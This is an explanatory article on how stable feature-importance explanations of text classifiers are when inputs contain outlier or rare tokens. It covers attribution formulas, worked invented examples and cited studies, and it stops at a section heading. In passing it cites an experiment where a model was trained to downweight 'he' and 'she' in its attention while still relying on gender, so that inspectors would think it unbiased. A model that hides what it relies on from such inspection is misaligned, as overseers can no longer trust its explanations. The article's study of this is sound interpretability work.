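# How stable feature-importance explanations of text models are when the input contains outliers or unusual tokens

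## What a feature-importance explanation is and what makes an input unusual

A feature-importance explanation gives each word or word fragment in a text a score that estimates how much it contributed to one output of a model. Researchers also call the explanation an attribution. If a classifier labels a film review as positive, the explanation might give "wonderful" a high score, "the" a score near zero and "dull" a negative one. Readers usually see the scores as colours over the text. Developers use them to find out why a model makes mistakes, or whether its output depends on something it shouldn't, such as the gender of a name.

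Feature-importance scores are harder to trust when a text contains an unusual token, such as a typing error, a random string, or a word that rarely appears in the training data. Such a token can change the model's output and the scores of other words, including words that were left unchanged.

### How a text becomes a probability

A language model does not work on words directly. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words where the word is common and fragments where it is not. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that it learned in training. Its layers combine these embeddings, and in a classifier they end in one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

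$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the tokens, $e_i$ the embedding of token $i$, and $f(x)$ the output to be explained, usually the probability of the predicted class. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) defines the explanation as a function from $n$ tokens to $n$ scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) writes these scores as a vector $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the estimated importance of token $i$. The same definition covers models that generate text, where $f(x)$ can be the log-probability of the generated sentence.

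### How the main methods compute the scores

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. It removes one token, runs the model again and records how far the output falls:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to classifiers of film reviews, but measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Across the test sentences containing it, "wonderful" averaged 9.5 in a network that processes the sentence in both directions and 0.7 in a simpler recurrent network, so a word's score depends on the model. Some words had negative scores, such as "revelatory", which scored −0.90 in a review that called a film flat but praised one performance. Removing the word brought the network closer to the correct label, which was negative.

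An invented example makes the arithmetic easy to follow. A classifier gives these probabilities of "positive" to four versions of a review:

| Version of the review | Key words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| The film was | neither | 0.50 |
| The film was wonderful | "wonderful" | 0.95 |
| The film was xqzvt | random string | 0.50 |
| The film was wonderful xqzvt | both | 0.75 |

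In the clean review, removing "wonderful" lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.50, so its leave-one-out score is 0.45. With the string added, removing "wonderful" lowers the probability from 0.75 to 0.50, so its score is 0.25. The string itself scores 0.75 − 0.95 = −0.20. The classifier still picks "positive" and the word "wonderful" is unchanged, but its score has fallen by 44%. On the log-odds scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, its score falls from 2.94 to 1.10, a 63% drop. The choice of scale therefore affects how unstable an explanation appears.

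LIME removes many words at once. It makes a large number of randomly thinned copies of the text, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, with more weight on copies close to the original:

$$f(x_z) \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i, \qquad a_i = w_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present in the copy and 0 if it is missing.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among the players of a cooperative game. A word's score is its average contribution over all orders in which the words could be added. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ tokens:

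$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big]$$

A text of 20 tokens has more than a million subsets, so programs estimate the sum from a sample of token orders. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to estimate it, Kernel SHAP, which sets LIME's sampling and weighting so that the results approximate Shapley values.

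Gradient × input needs no deletion. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a token's embedding, and the method multiplies it with the embedding itself:

$$a_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial e_i}$$

In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022) explain why the gradient is multiplied by the input. In a linear model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient for feature $i$ is $w_i$, but the feature adds $w_i x_i$ to the output, so a large feature with a small weight can still contribute a lot. The method fails where the output has levelled off, because the gradient there is close to zero however much the word matters.

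Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a path from an uninformative baseline $b$, often a row of all-zero embeddings, to the real input:

$$a_i = (e_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(e - b)\big)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

These scores satisfy completeness, which means they add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, the model's output minus its output on the baseline. Shapley values also satisfy it, with the empty text as the baseline. Leave-one-out scores do not satisfy it. In the example, the two leave-one-out scores add up to 0.05, but the model's output is 0.25 higher for the review with both key words than for the review with neither.

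Attention weights are numbers that a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, computes anyway. Each layer replaces a token's vector with a weighted average of vectors from the whole text, and the explanation simply reports the weights:

$$h = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \alpha_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a word counts against the prediction. Researchers have long disputed whether attention explains predictions at all. Lyu and colleagues point out that in the upper layers, the weights apply to vectors that already mix information from several tokens.

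A rationale model builds the explanation into the prediction. One part selects words and a second part predicts from the selection alone:

$$z = \mathrm{select}(x) \in \{0,1\}^n, \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{predict}(z \odot x), \qquad a_i = z_i$$

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) presented *ERASER*, a set of seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting passages. They treat models whose first part chooses words for the second part as faithful by construction, because it is certain which words the second part received. It remains unknown why the first part chose those words.

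### Three kinds of unusual input

An input is unusual only relative to the model's training data. It can be unusual in three ways, and findings about one do not necessarily apply to the others.

An **outlier token** is a single token in an otherwise ordinary text that is rare in the training data or does not fit its context. The string "xqzvt" is rare in any context. "Parsnip" is a normal English word, but it would be an outlier if added to the end of "The film was wonderful". Rarity is a matter of degree, and for some models we can measure it by counting how often a word appears in the training text. In *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021) counted words in the English Wikipedia, the main source of training text for the language model BERT. They found "mobilize" 6,904 times and "finalize" 2,540 times, but did not find "tribalize" or "templatize" at all.

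An **atypical text**, taken as a whole, differs from the training data. For example, a classifier trained on film reviews may receive a doctor's note or a legal contract. Every word in it can be common, and removing any single token would not make the text typical.

An **artificial input** is an altered text that an explanation method or a test builds and feeds to the model. To explain "The film was wonderful", leave-one-out has to run the classifier on "The film was", which no reviewer would write. Miglani and colleagues give the example of a prompt about a man in Palm Coast, Florida: without "Palm" it no longer names a real city, and the output may shift for that reason alone. They recommend replacing the name with that of another city. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid a gap in the text in a different way. Their score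 compares the probability of a response $r$ to the prompt $p$ with its probability when the token at position $i$ is unknown:

$$a_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p_{\setminus i})}$$

The denominator averages over every token that could stand at that position, weighted by the model's own probability for it.

The three kinds can occur together. Leave-one-out on a text of $n$ tokens, one of them an outlier, produces $n$ artificial inputs, and all but one still contain the outlier. If the resulting scores look odd, the cause could be the outlier, the deletions or the combination of the two.

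### When a rare word turns into several tokens

Rare words also change the number of scores. BERT's tokenizer keeps "stabilize" whole but splits "templatize" into four tokens, te, ##mp, ##lat and ##ize, where the two hash signs mark the continuation of a word. A token-level explanation therefore gives "templatize" four scores and "stabilize" one. Even a one-letter difference can change the number of tokens. According to *diagNNose* (2020), which describes software for analysing language models, RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps "confuse" whole but splits "confuses" into "conf" and "uses".

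The pieces a tokenizer cuts a word into may carry the wrong meaning. "Superbizarre" is a negative word, but BERT's tokenizer cuts it in a way that creates an association with "superb". Hofmann and colleagues measured the effect of such cuts by training BERT to classify words like this, once with its usual tokenizer and once with cuts at the borders between prefix, stem and suffix. With the second method, the accuracy measure F1, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.664 to 0.701 on words from Reddit and from 0.624 to 0.639 on words from Amazon reviews. It helped with words that occurred up to 500 times, but BERT's usual tokenizer did as well or better on more frequent words. These results give a reason to expect strange importance scores for rare words, but Hofmann and colleagues tested only predictions and did not compute such scores.

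Comparing explanations word by word requires merging the scores of each word's fragments, and there is no agreed rule for doing this. *More Than Words* (2021) uses the average, so "ailments", which BERT's tokenizer splits into three fragments, gets the mean of three scores. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses the maximum. A third option is to add the scores, which preserves completeness. *DePass* (2025), which introduces its own scoring method, notes that token scores may be spread across a word's fragments. If "wonderful" scores 0.30 as one token and a misspelling of it splits into fragments that score 0.20, 0.10 and 0.00, the merged score is 0.30 by addition, 0.20 by the maximum and 0.10 by the average. With averaging, the word seems to lose two thirds of its importance, but only because of the merging rule.

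### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Lyu and colleagues regard it as the most basic requirement, but they observe that the field has no consistent formal definition and that researchers tend to define it by whichever test they run. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions. The scores must predict, within a set tolerance, what happens when someone alters the input. The alterations must also be of a kind that the model's training covered, which excludes many artificial inputs.

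Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people consider important. Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to separate it from faithfulness. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but not plausible, while a list of the words that readers found important would be plausible even though it had nothing to do with the model. Sun adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as making a better decision.

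Readers also misjudge the scores they see. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences with random importance scores shown as colours, and collected 7,500 ratings of how important a word had been to the model. The crowdworkers rated short words as less important than their colour indicated. A long random string in a review might likewise look more important than its score indicates, though the study did not test random strings.

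Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes in a way that should not matter. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, reports that this property is also called "input consistency". According to Lyu and colleagues, the early version required similar scores for similar inputs. Later versions also require similar model outputs, since otherwise a change in the model's behavior would be blamed on the explanation. In the review with the random string, the fall in the score of "wonderful" from 0.45 to 0.25 counts as instability if "similar output" means the same predicted class. If it means nearly the same probability, the test doesn't apply, because the output fell from 0.95 to 0.75.

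### The measures

Two measures from *ERASER* are the usual tests of faithfulness. Let $r$ be the words with the highest scores. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when these words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only they are kept:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues set the number of words in $r$ to the average length of the passages that people marked in each dataset. They also use a version that averages over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens.

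In the invented example, "wonderful" is the top word with or without the string. If "The film was" stays in place throughout, adding the string lowers comprehensiveness from 0.45 to 0.25 and sufficiency from 0 to 0.75 − 0.95 = −0.20. The same explanation then looks worse on comprehensiveness but better on sufficiency, so values from clean and noisy texts are not directly comparable.

In practice, too, one explanation method can be more plausible while another is more faithful. For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention weights matched the passages people had marked better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where random scores got 0.259 and 1 is perfect agreement). LIME had higher comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, at 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores.

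Both measures are still in use. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applies them to 100 texts and, on one task, reports a comprehensiveness of 4.80 log-odds for LIME and 4.14 for leave-one-out. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses a different convention. It defines sufficiency as the share of the generated text's meaning that survives, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good there.

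Stability needs a comparison between two lists of scores, one from before the change to the text and one from after it. Rank correlation compares the order of the words. In Spearman's version, $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$, and for lists without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The result is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring words that both lists have in common. With $T_k$ for the set of top words:

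$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|T_k(\mathbf{a}) \cap T_k(\mathbf{a}')|}{k}$$

In this example, the words of the clean review score 0.02 for "the", 0.10 for "film", 0.01 for "was" and 0.45 for "wonderful". After the insertion, they score 0.01, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.25. "The" and "was" have swapped places, which lowers the rank correlation to 0.8 even though both words are nearly irrelevant. The top-2 overlap is 1. Neither measure reflects that "wonderful" has lost almost half of its score. In long texts, most words score close to zero and their order is largely arbitrary, which can lower the correlation much further. The inserted string does not appear in the clean review, so a study has to either leave it out of both measures or give it a score of zero in the clean review, and should report which it did.

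## Whether a good explanation should ignore an outlier

In the invented review "The film was wonderful xqzvt", the random string lowers the importance score of "wonderful" from 0.45 to 0.25. Whether this is a defect of the explanation depends on how the string affected the classifier and what readers want the explanation for. Many readers would call it a defect because the string means nothing and the review is as positive as before.

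### The argument for ignoring it

The argument starts from the task. An irrelevant token carries no evidence about the true label $y$, so someone who already knows the text $x$ learns nothing more from the outlier token $o$:

$$P(y \mid x, o) = P(y \mid x)$$

This argument applies only to tokens that are irrelevant as well as unusual, such as "xqzvt". "Superbizarre" is rare but still expresses an opinion, and the name of a rare drug may be the most informative word in a doctor's note.

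The next premise is that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, state it most directly, for input changes too slight to affect the prediction much. They argue that an explanation that is valid around an input should stay roughly constant there, and that it must also hold for neighbouring inputs if people are to use it to predict the model's output on them. Their experiments used images and tabular data. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) applies the premise to text and tries to keep the model's prediction fixed, so that the test measures the explanation method rather than the success of an attack on the model. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (2021) reports stability alongside comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and treats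 higher stability as better.

The last premise concerns the people who read explanations. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, observe that users often assume an explanation for one input also applies to similar-looking inputs, and may act wrongly if it doesn't. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, describe a classifier that labels a tissue image malignant. The explanation highlights one region, and a doctor examines that region or looks for the same features in other patients. If a visually identical image gets the same label but the explanation highlights a different region, the doctor has little reason to trust either explanation. With text, the explanation for a flagged comment might highlight an insult, then highlight a different word after the writer corrects a typing error, leaving a moderator with the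 same problem.

Together, the premises seem to show that adding "xqzvt" should leave the explanation unchanged. But the premise about the task does not guarantee that the one about similar inputs applies, because a token can be irrelevant to a film review's label without the two texts being similar for the model. With images, researchers can at least keep the change to each pixel very small. Lyu and colleagues point out that text has no good equivalent. If someone replaces a word with a near-synonym, nobody knows whether the model's internal representations are also close, and adding a little noise to an embedding may produce a vector that matches no word. Inserting a random string is a small change only to a human reader, so the published requirement applies to outlier tokens only indirectly.

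### The comparison with statistics

Statisticians also want their estimates to resist outliers. The measurements 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 have a mean of 12 and a median of 12. If someone types 140 instead of 14, the mean rises to 37.2 while the median stays at 12. The median is the safer estimate here because the 140 is a mistake and carries no information about the measured quantity.

This comparison is a good argument for a robust classifier, since a single nonsense string should affect the predicted sentiment as little as the typing error affects the median. It's a weaker argument for a robust explanation, because an explanation describes how a particular output came about, whereas an estimate describes something outside the data. Someone who asks why the mean is 37.2 needs to know that the mistyped 140 contributed 140/5 = 28 of it, so an explanation that left it out would be wrong even though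 it would look sensible.

### When the model uses the token

In the review, too, the string lowers the classifier's probability of "positive", so the classifier does use it, although no sensible reader would. An explanation that gave the string a score of zero and left "wonderful" at 0.45 would be stable but unfaithful, and a developer who relied on it would not find out that random strings affect the classifier's output.

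Trained models do depart this far from human reading. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, trained a BERT model on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, and then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, and in most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A person would consider the question essential, but an explanation that rated it essential would have been wrong about the model. The experiment removed relevant text instead of adding irrelevant text, but it shows that importance for the task is a poor guide to importance for the model.

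*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes how a plausible but unfaithful explanation can mislead a judge, who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pay very little attention to "he" and "she" while still relying on gender. Anyone who inspected the attention weights would have thought the model unbiased. "He" and "she" are common words, but an explanation that leaves out a rare name or an odd spelling could do the same harm.

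Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that uses background noise as well as the object in the picture. They think an explanation meant for debugging should probably include the noisy pixels. If the aim is to understand both the model and the thing it models, they want only what the model uses consistently across similar inputs, and then the explanation may have to be more stable than the model itself. For example, a linguist who uses the review classifier to study how reviewers express approval has no interest in "xqzvt". This purpose is legitimate, but the resulting scores describe how the classifier usually treats such reviews and should not be presented as the explanation of one particular output.

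### Four combinations of output and score

Whether an explanation treats an outlier correctly depends on whether adding the outlier changes the model's output and whether the explanation gives the outlier a score far from zero.

| | Outlier scores far from zero | Outlier scores near zero |
|---|---|---|
| **Output moves** | The explanation shows a real effect | The explanation misses the effect or assigns it to other words |
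| **Output stays the same** | The score is an error, or it reveals a use that the output does not show | The score is correct, or it misses such a use |

If the outlier changes the output, it should normally get a score well away from zero. Leave-one-out always gives it one, because the score is the change in output, which is −0.20 for the string in the example. A method that satisfies completeness must also reflect the change somewhere in its scores, because they now have to add up to a different total. But it could put the whole change on "wonderful" and leave the string at zero. This is partly justified, because "The film was" and "The film was xqzvt" both get 0.50, so the string has no effect on its own and only weakens "wonderful". However, the reader would see a lower score for "wonderful" without seeing what caused it.

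An unchanged output is harder to interpret because the model may still have used the token, so a score far from zero is not necessarily an error. Two more invented classifiers illustrate this. Both give exactly the same probability for the clean review and the review with the string.

| Version of the review | Classifier with cancelling effects | Classifier with redundant words |
|---|---|---|
| The film was | 0.50 | 0.50 |
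| The film was wonderful | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The film was xqzvt | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| The film was wonderful xqzvt | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the classifier with cancelling effects, the string by itself raises the probability of "positive" by 0.23, perhaps because excited reviewers in the training data tended to hit random keys. It also reduces the contribution of "wonderful" from 0.45 to 0.22. The two effects cancel, so the output stays at 0.95. Leave-one-out gives the string a score of zero and lowers the score for "wonderful" to 0.22. A stability test would count this as a failure, since the score for "wonderful" has halved while the output has not changed. But the lower score is correct as a measure of removal, because taking "wonderful" out of the longer review lowers the probability by only 0.22.

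In the classifier with redundant words, either "wonderful" or the string is enough for a confident prediction. This could happen if the string were a product code that appeared only in positive training reviews. Researchers sometimes plant such shortcut words on purpose. Removing either one leaves the other, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Shapley values also count the orders in which the string comes before "wonderful", and give each 0.225. They show that the classifier treats a meaningless code as praise, but they also halve the score of "wonderful". Here, the explanation that ignores the outlier hides a serious fault, even though adding the outlier had no visible effect.

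### What the usual tests assume

Jacovi and Goldberg grouped existing tests of faithfulness by their underlying assumptions, which researchers often leave unstated. They described three assumptions that are common in practice and left open whether those assumptions are true.

The **Model Assumption** is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption because different sorting algorithms return the same list through different steps.

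The **Prediction Assumption** is the one that matters most for outliers. It holds that on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. With $r(x)$ for the model's reasoning on input $x$:

$$x \approx x' \;\Rightarrow\; \big[\, f(x) \approx f(x') \iff r(x) \approx r(x') \,\big]$$

If this is true, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs must be unfaithful, which is the central premise of the argument for ignoring outliers. The two classifiers in the table are a counterexample if the clean and altered reviews count as similar, because their outputs are identical but they use the words differently. Lyu and colleagues make the same point with two pictures of a cat that differ only in fur length. A model could recognise one by its body shape and the other by its ears, with equal confidence.

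The **Linearity Assumption** is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. If $c(x_i)$ is the contribution of token $i$ and $b$ a constant, this means

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i c(x_i)$$

Under this assumption, adding an outlier adds $c(o)$ to the output and leaves every other contribution unchanged. Anyone who expects "wonderful" to keep its score relies on this assumption. The original example already violates it, because the string changes how much "wonderful" adds, so no single value of $c$ for that word fits both reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the assumption has been justifiably criticized, and they do not commit to it.

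They also object to how researchers use such tests. Every explanation simplifies the model, so it will always fail on some input, and another counterexample proves little. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for each task and each region of the input. A method might be good enough for ordinary reviews but unreliable for reviews with random strings, and knowing this is more useful than just calling the method "unfaithful".

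### When a changed word changes the reasoning

Ju and colleagues tested the Prediction Assumption on a real model. Using a disputed explanation method to find out whether the model's reasoning had changed would have been circular, so they trained a rationale model, whose selected words show directly what information the prediction is based on. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the model selected 20% of the words and reached 85.6% accuracy.

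They then replaced 10% or 20% of the words in each sentence with words of similar meaning, searching for replacements that changed the selection as much as possible without changing the predicted label. They counted a synonym as the same word when comparing selections. With 10% of the words replaced, they found a version with no selected word in common with the original for 31.8% of the sentences, and the average overlap, measured by F1, was 0.32. With 20% replaced, the share rose to 50.5% and the average overlap fell to 0.18. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the overlap was higher, at 0.37 to 0.52 depending on the test set and the share of words replaced.

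These results undermine any test that treats a change in the scores without a change in the label as a fault of the explanation method. Ju and colleagues explain that the label is a weak check because, with two classes, a model that reasoned at random would still give the same label half the time. However, their numbers come from a worst-case search and from short sentences in which the model selects only a few words, so a complete change in the selection is easier to produce than in a long text. The replacements were also ordinary words, so the numbers don't measure how often a random string or a typing error changes the selection.

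For future tests, Ju and colleagues suggest training models to resist such attacks, or leaving out predictions with low confidence. Leaving out those predictions is easy, but it would remove many of the texts in which an outlier had a strong effect. Explanations would then look more stable in the tests than users would find them.

### Similarity by the model's own output

Requiring nearly the same probability is stricter than requiring the same label. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show two almost identical photographs of a dog. A classifier gave them probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their explanations differed greatly. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, turn this stricter condition into a definition. They object that earlier tests call two inputs similar because they look similar to people or are numerically close, even though the model may treat them very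 differently. In one demonstration, faint random noise caused a model to misclassify about half of the altered images.

In their definition, an input $\tilde{x}$ is similar to $x$ if it is close to $x$ and the logit of the predicted class, $F_y$, is close as well:

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho$$

Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness, is the average distance between the explanation of $x$ and the explanations of such inputs:

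$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\, \big\|\mathbf{a}(x) - \mathbf{a}(\tilde{x})\big\|_2$$

A low value means a stable explanation. To find similar inputs, they trained a small image generator for each picture to produce near copies with a similar logit. They compared explanation methods on a well-trained and a badly trained model for each of three image collections. Their measure ranked the methods in the same order for both models, but an older measure did not. On small photographs, the older measure placed integrated gradients last for the well-trained model and fourth for the badly trained one.

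Kiourti and colleagues take the constant order as evidence that they are measuring the explanation methods rather than the models. This is weak evidence, because an unrelated property of the methods could also produce it. For example, Subhash and colleagues warn that plain distances are hard to compare between methods whose scores have different ranges. Stability by this measure also doesn't imply faithfulness. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the input, was the second most stable method, but its scores agreed least with what happened when the researchers removed parts of the image. Integrated gradients and gradient × input were less stable but agreed better.

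The definition would improve tests with outlier tokens, since it excludes insertions that clearly change the output. How much it excludes depends on $\delta$, which is 5.0 in the examples that Kiourti and colleagues show. The string in the original review lowers the log-odds of "positive" by only about 1.8, so if the logit of "negative" stays the same, the two reviews would still count as having similar outputs. A smaller $\delta$ would solve this problem but not the problem of cancelling effects or redundant words, where the output does not change at all. All the experiments used images. A version for text would need a different limit on the change to the input, because an inserted token is not a small numerical change.

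### A conditional requirement

Lyu and colleagues endorse a principle they call input sensitivity, under which an explanation should change when a change in the input affects the prediction and stay the same when it does not. An explanation can therefore react to an outlier that changes the output. But the cancelling and redundant words show that the explanation should instead change when the model uses the input differently, whether or not the output changes.

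This requirement follows from faithfulness alone. Let $\mathbf{u}(x)$ be the true contributions of the words that both texts share, $\mathbf{a}(x)$ the scores that the explanation gives them, and $D$ a distance between two such lists. Suppose the explanation is faithful to within $\varepsilon$ on both texts, so that $D(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{u}) \le \varepsilon$ each time. The triangle inequality then gives

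$$D(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{u}') - 2\varepsilon \;\le\; D(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{a}') \;\le\; D(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{u}') + 2\varepsilon$$

The right-hand side limits the change in the scores to the change in the model's use of the words, plus a margin for error. The left-hand side requires the scores to change when that use has changed a lot, which rules out an explanation that gives "wonderful" the same score in every text. Subhash and colleagues similarly recommend making explanations as robust as possible subject to a constraint on faithfulness. They add that explanations can change faster than the model does. Raw gradients, for example, tend to be noisy even where the output is steady, and averaging them over nearby inputs can make them both more stable and more faithful.

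However, nobody can observe $\mathbf{u}$ directly, and its value depends on the meaning of "use". If "use" means the effect of removing a word, the requirement gives clear results for the original review. The true contribution of "wonderful" falls from 0.45 to 0.25 when the string is added, so an explanation that keeps it at 0.45 in both texts must be wrong by at least 0.10 in one of them. If the contribution had stayed at 0.45 and the explanation had lowered the score to 0.25, it would also be wrong by at least 0.10 in one of the texts, because the score would have changed although the string had not affected how the model used the word.

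## How an unusual token changes the scores of each explanation method

Adding the string "xqzvt" to the review lowers the leave-one-out score of "wonderful" from 0.45 to 0.25. Other methods give different scores for the review with and without the string, because they divide the string's effect among the words differently. The formulas are enough to show how this happens, but not how large the changes are in trained models. Researchers have measured the embeddings and attention weights of unusual tokens far more often than their importance scores.

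### What completeness requires

Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, call "conservation". Let $x'$ be the text $x$ with the outlier $o$ added, and $a_i'$ the score of word $i$ in the longer text. If the baseline output is the same for both texts, subtracting one sum of scores from the other gives

$$a_o + \sum_i (a_i' - a_i) = f(x') - f(x)$$

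The sum runs over the words that both texts share. If the tokenizer splits the outlier into fragments, $a_o$ is the total of their scores. When the outlier changes the output, the right-hand side is nonzero, so a complete method must give the outlier a nonzero score or change at least one other score.

Shapley values for the running example confirm this. "Wonderful" adds 0.45 if it comes before the string and 0.25 if it comes after it, so its score is 0.35. The string adds nothing if it comes first and −0.20 if it comes second, so its score is −0.10. In the clean review, "wonderful" scores 0.45. The equation holds:

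$$-0.10 + (0.35 - 0.45) = -0.20 = 0.75 - 0.95$$

The same sum for leave-one-out is −0.20 + (0.25 − 0.45) = −0.40, which is twice the real change. Because the string has no effect by itself and only weakens "wonderful", leave-one-out attributes the full loss to each of them, while Shapley values split it equally.

The split also determines how visible the change is. Suppose a string lowered the output of a longer review by the same 0.20, but by weakening five words by 0.04 each. Its own Shapley value would again be −0.10, but each of the five words would lose only 0.02. A reader would hardly notice these changes, although together they equal the loss for "wonderful" in the short review.

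Scores from a complete method can change even when the output does not, because completeness only requires the changes to sum to zero. In the invented classifier with cancelling effects, the string raises the output by itself but weakens "wonderful". The string gets a Shapley value of 0.115, and the value for "wonderful" falls from 0.45 to 0.335.

With integrated gradients, inserting a token may also change the baseline output, because it adds a vector to the baseline input that the model may respond to. If the baseline output fell from 0.50 to 0.47, the left-hand side of the equation would be −0.17 instead of −0.20. Studies that insert tokens should therefore report the baseline outputs for both texts.

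### Gradient × input and the size of the embedding

A token can get a high gradient × input score simply because its embedding is large. The following invented embeddings have only two numbers each:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | (1, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.40 |
| Outlier with a large embedding | (4, −1) | (0.15, 0.1) | 0.50 |
| Outlier with a small embedding | (0.1, 0.05) | (0.15, 0.1) | 0.02 |

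The outlier's gradient is half that of "wonderful" in both cases, but the outlier ranks first with the large embedding and last with the small one. The two outlier embeddings also differ in direction, but multiplying the small one by 40, to (4, 2), raises its score from 0.02 to 0.80, so size alone can reverse the ranking.

In a linear model, the high score would be correct. In other models, gradient × input only estimates what would happen if zeros replaced the embedding:

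$$f(x) - f(x_{e_i \to 0}) \approx e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial e_i}$$

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same between the embedding and zero, which is less likely when the embedding is far from zero. For example, the output $f(e) = 1 - \exp(-e)$ levels off as the embedding $e$, here a single number, increases. At $e = 0.1$, the estimate is 0.090 and the true difference is 0.095. At $e = 4$, the estimate is 0.07 and the true difference is 0.98.

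*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) offers related evidence from a search for tokens that disturb a language model. It uses gradients to estimate how uncertain the model would become if another token replaced the current one. It attributes the errors of earlier search methods to tokens that lie far apart in the embedding space, and considers only the 32 nearest neighbours at each step. Although it estimates uncertainty, it uses the same first-order approximation as gradient × input.

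Transformers complicate the matter because they contain normalisation steps, which bring vectors to a standard size. If a model normalises an embedding before doing anything else with it, doubling the embedding changes nothing downstream. The gradient halves, and the score stays the same. Ali and colleagues proved a more general problem for LayerNorm, a common normalisation step. With $V$ for the variance of the values that enter the step and $\epsilon$ for a small constant that prevents division by zero,

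$$\text{total score before the step} = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + V} \times \text{total score after it}$$

If $V$ is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, almost all of the total disappears. They also proved that attention layers can break completeness, so that some parts of the model count too much or too little in the explanation. To fix these problems, they treat the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants when computing the gradient. The score then depends on the normalised vector, which should remove much of the influence of embedding size, but they did not test this on outlier tokens.

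The reversal in the table can therefore happen, but how often it does depends on the architecture. Real models also add position information to the embedding and route some vectors around the normalisation steps, so neither the simple multiplication nor the perfect cancellation describes them exactly.

### The embeddings of rare words

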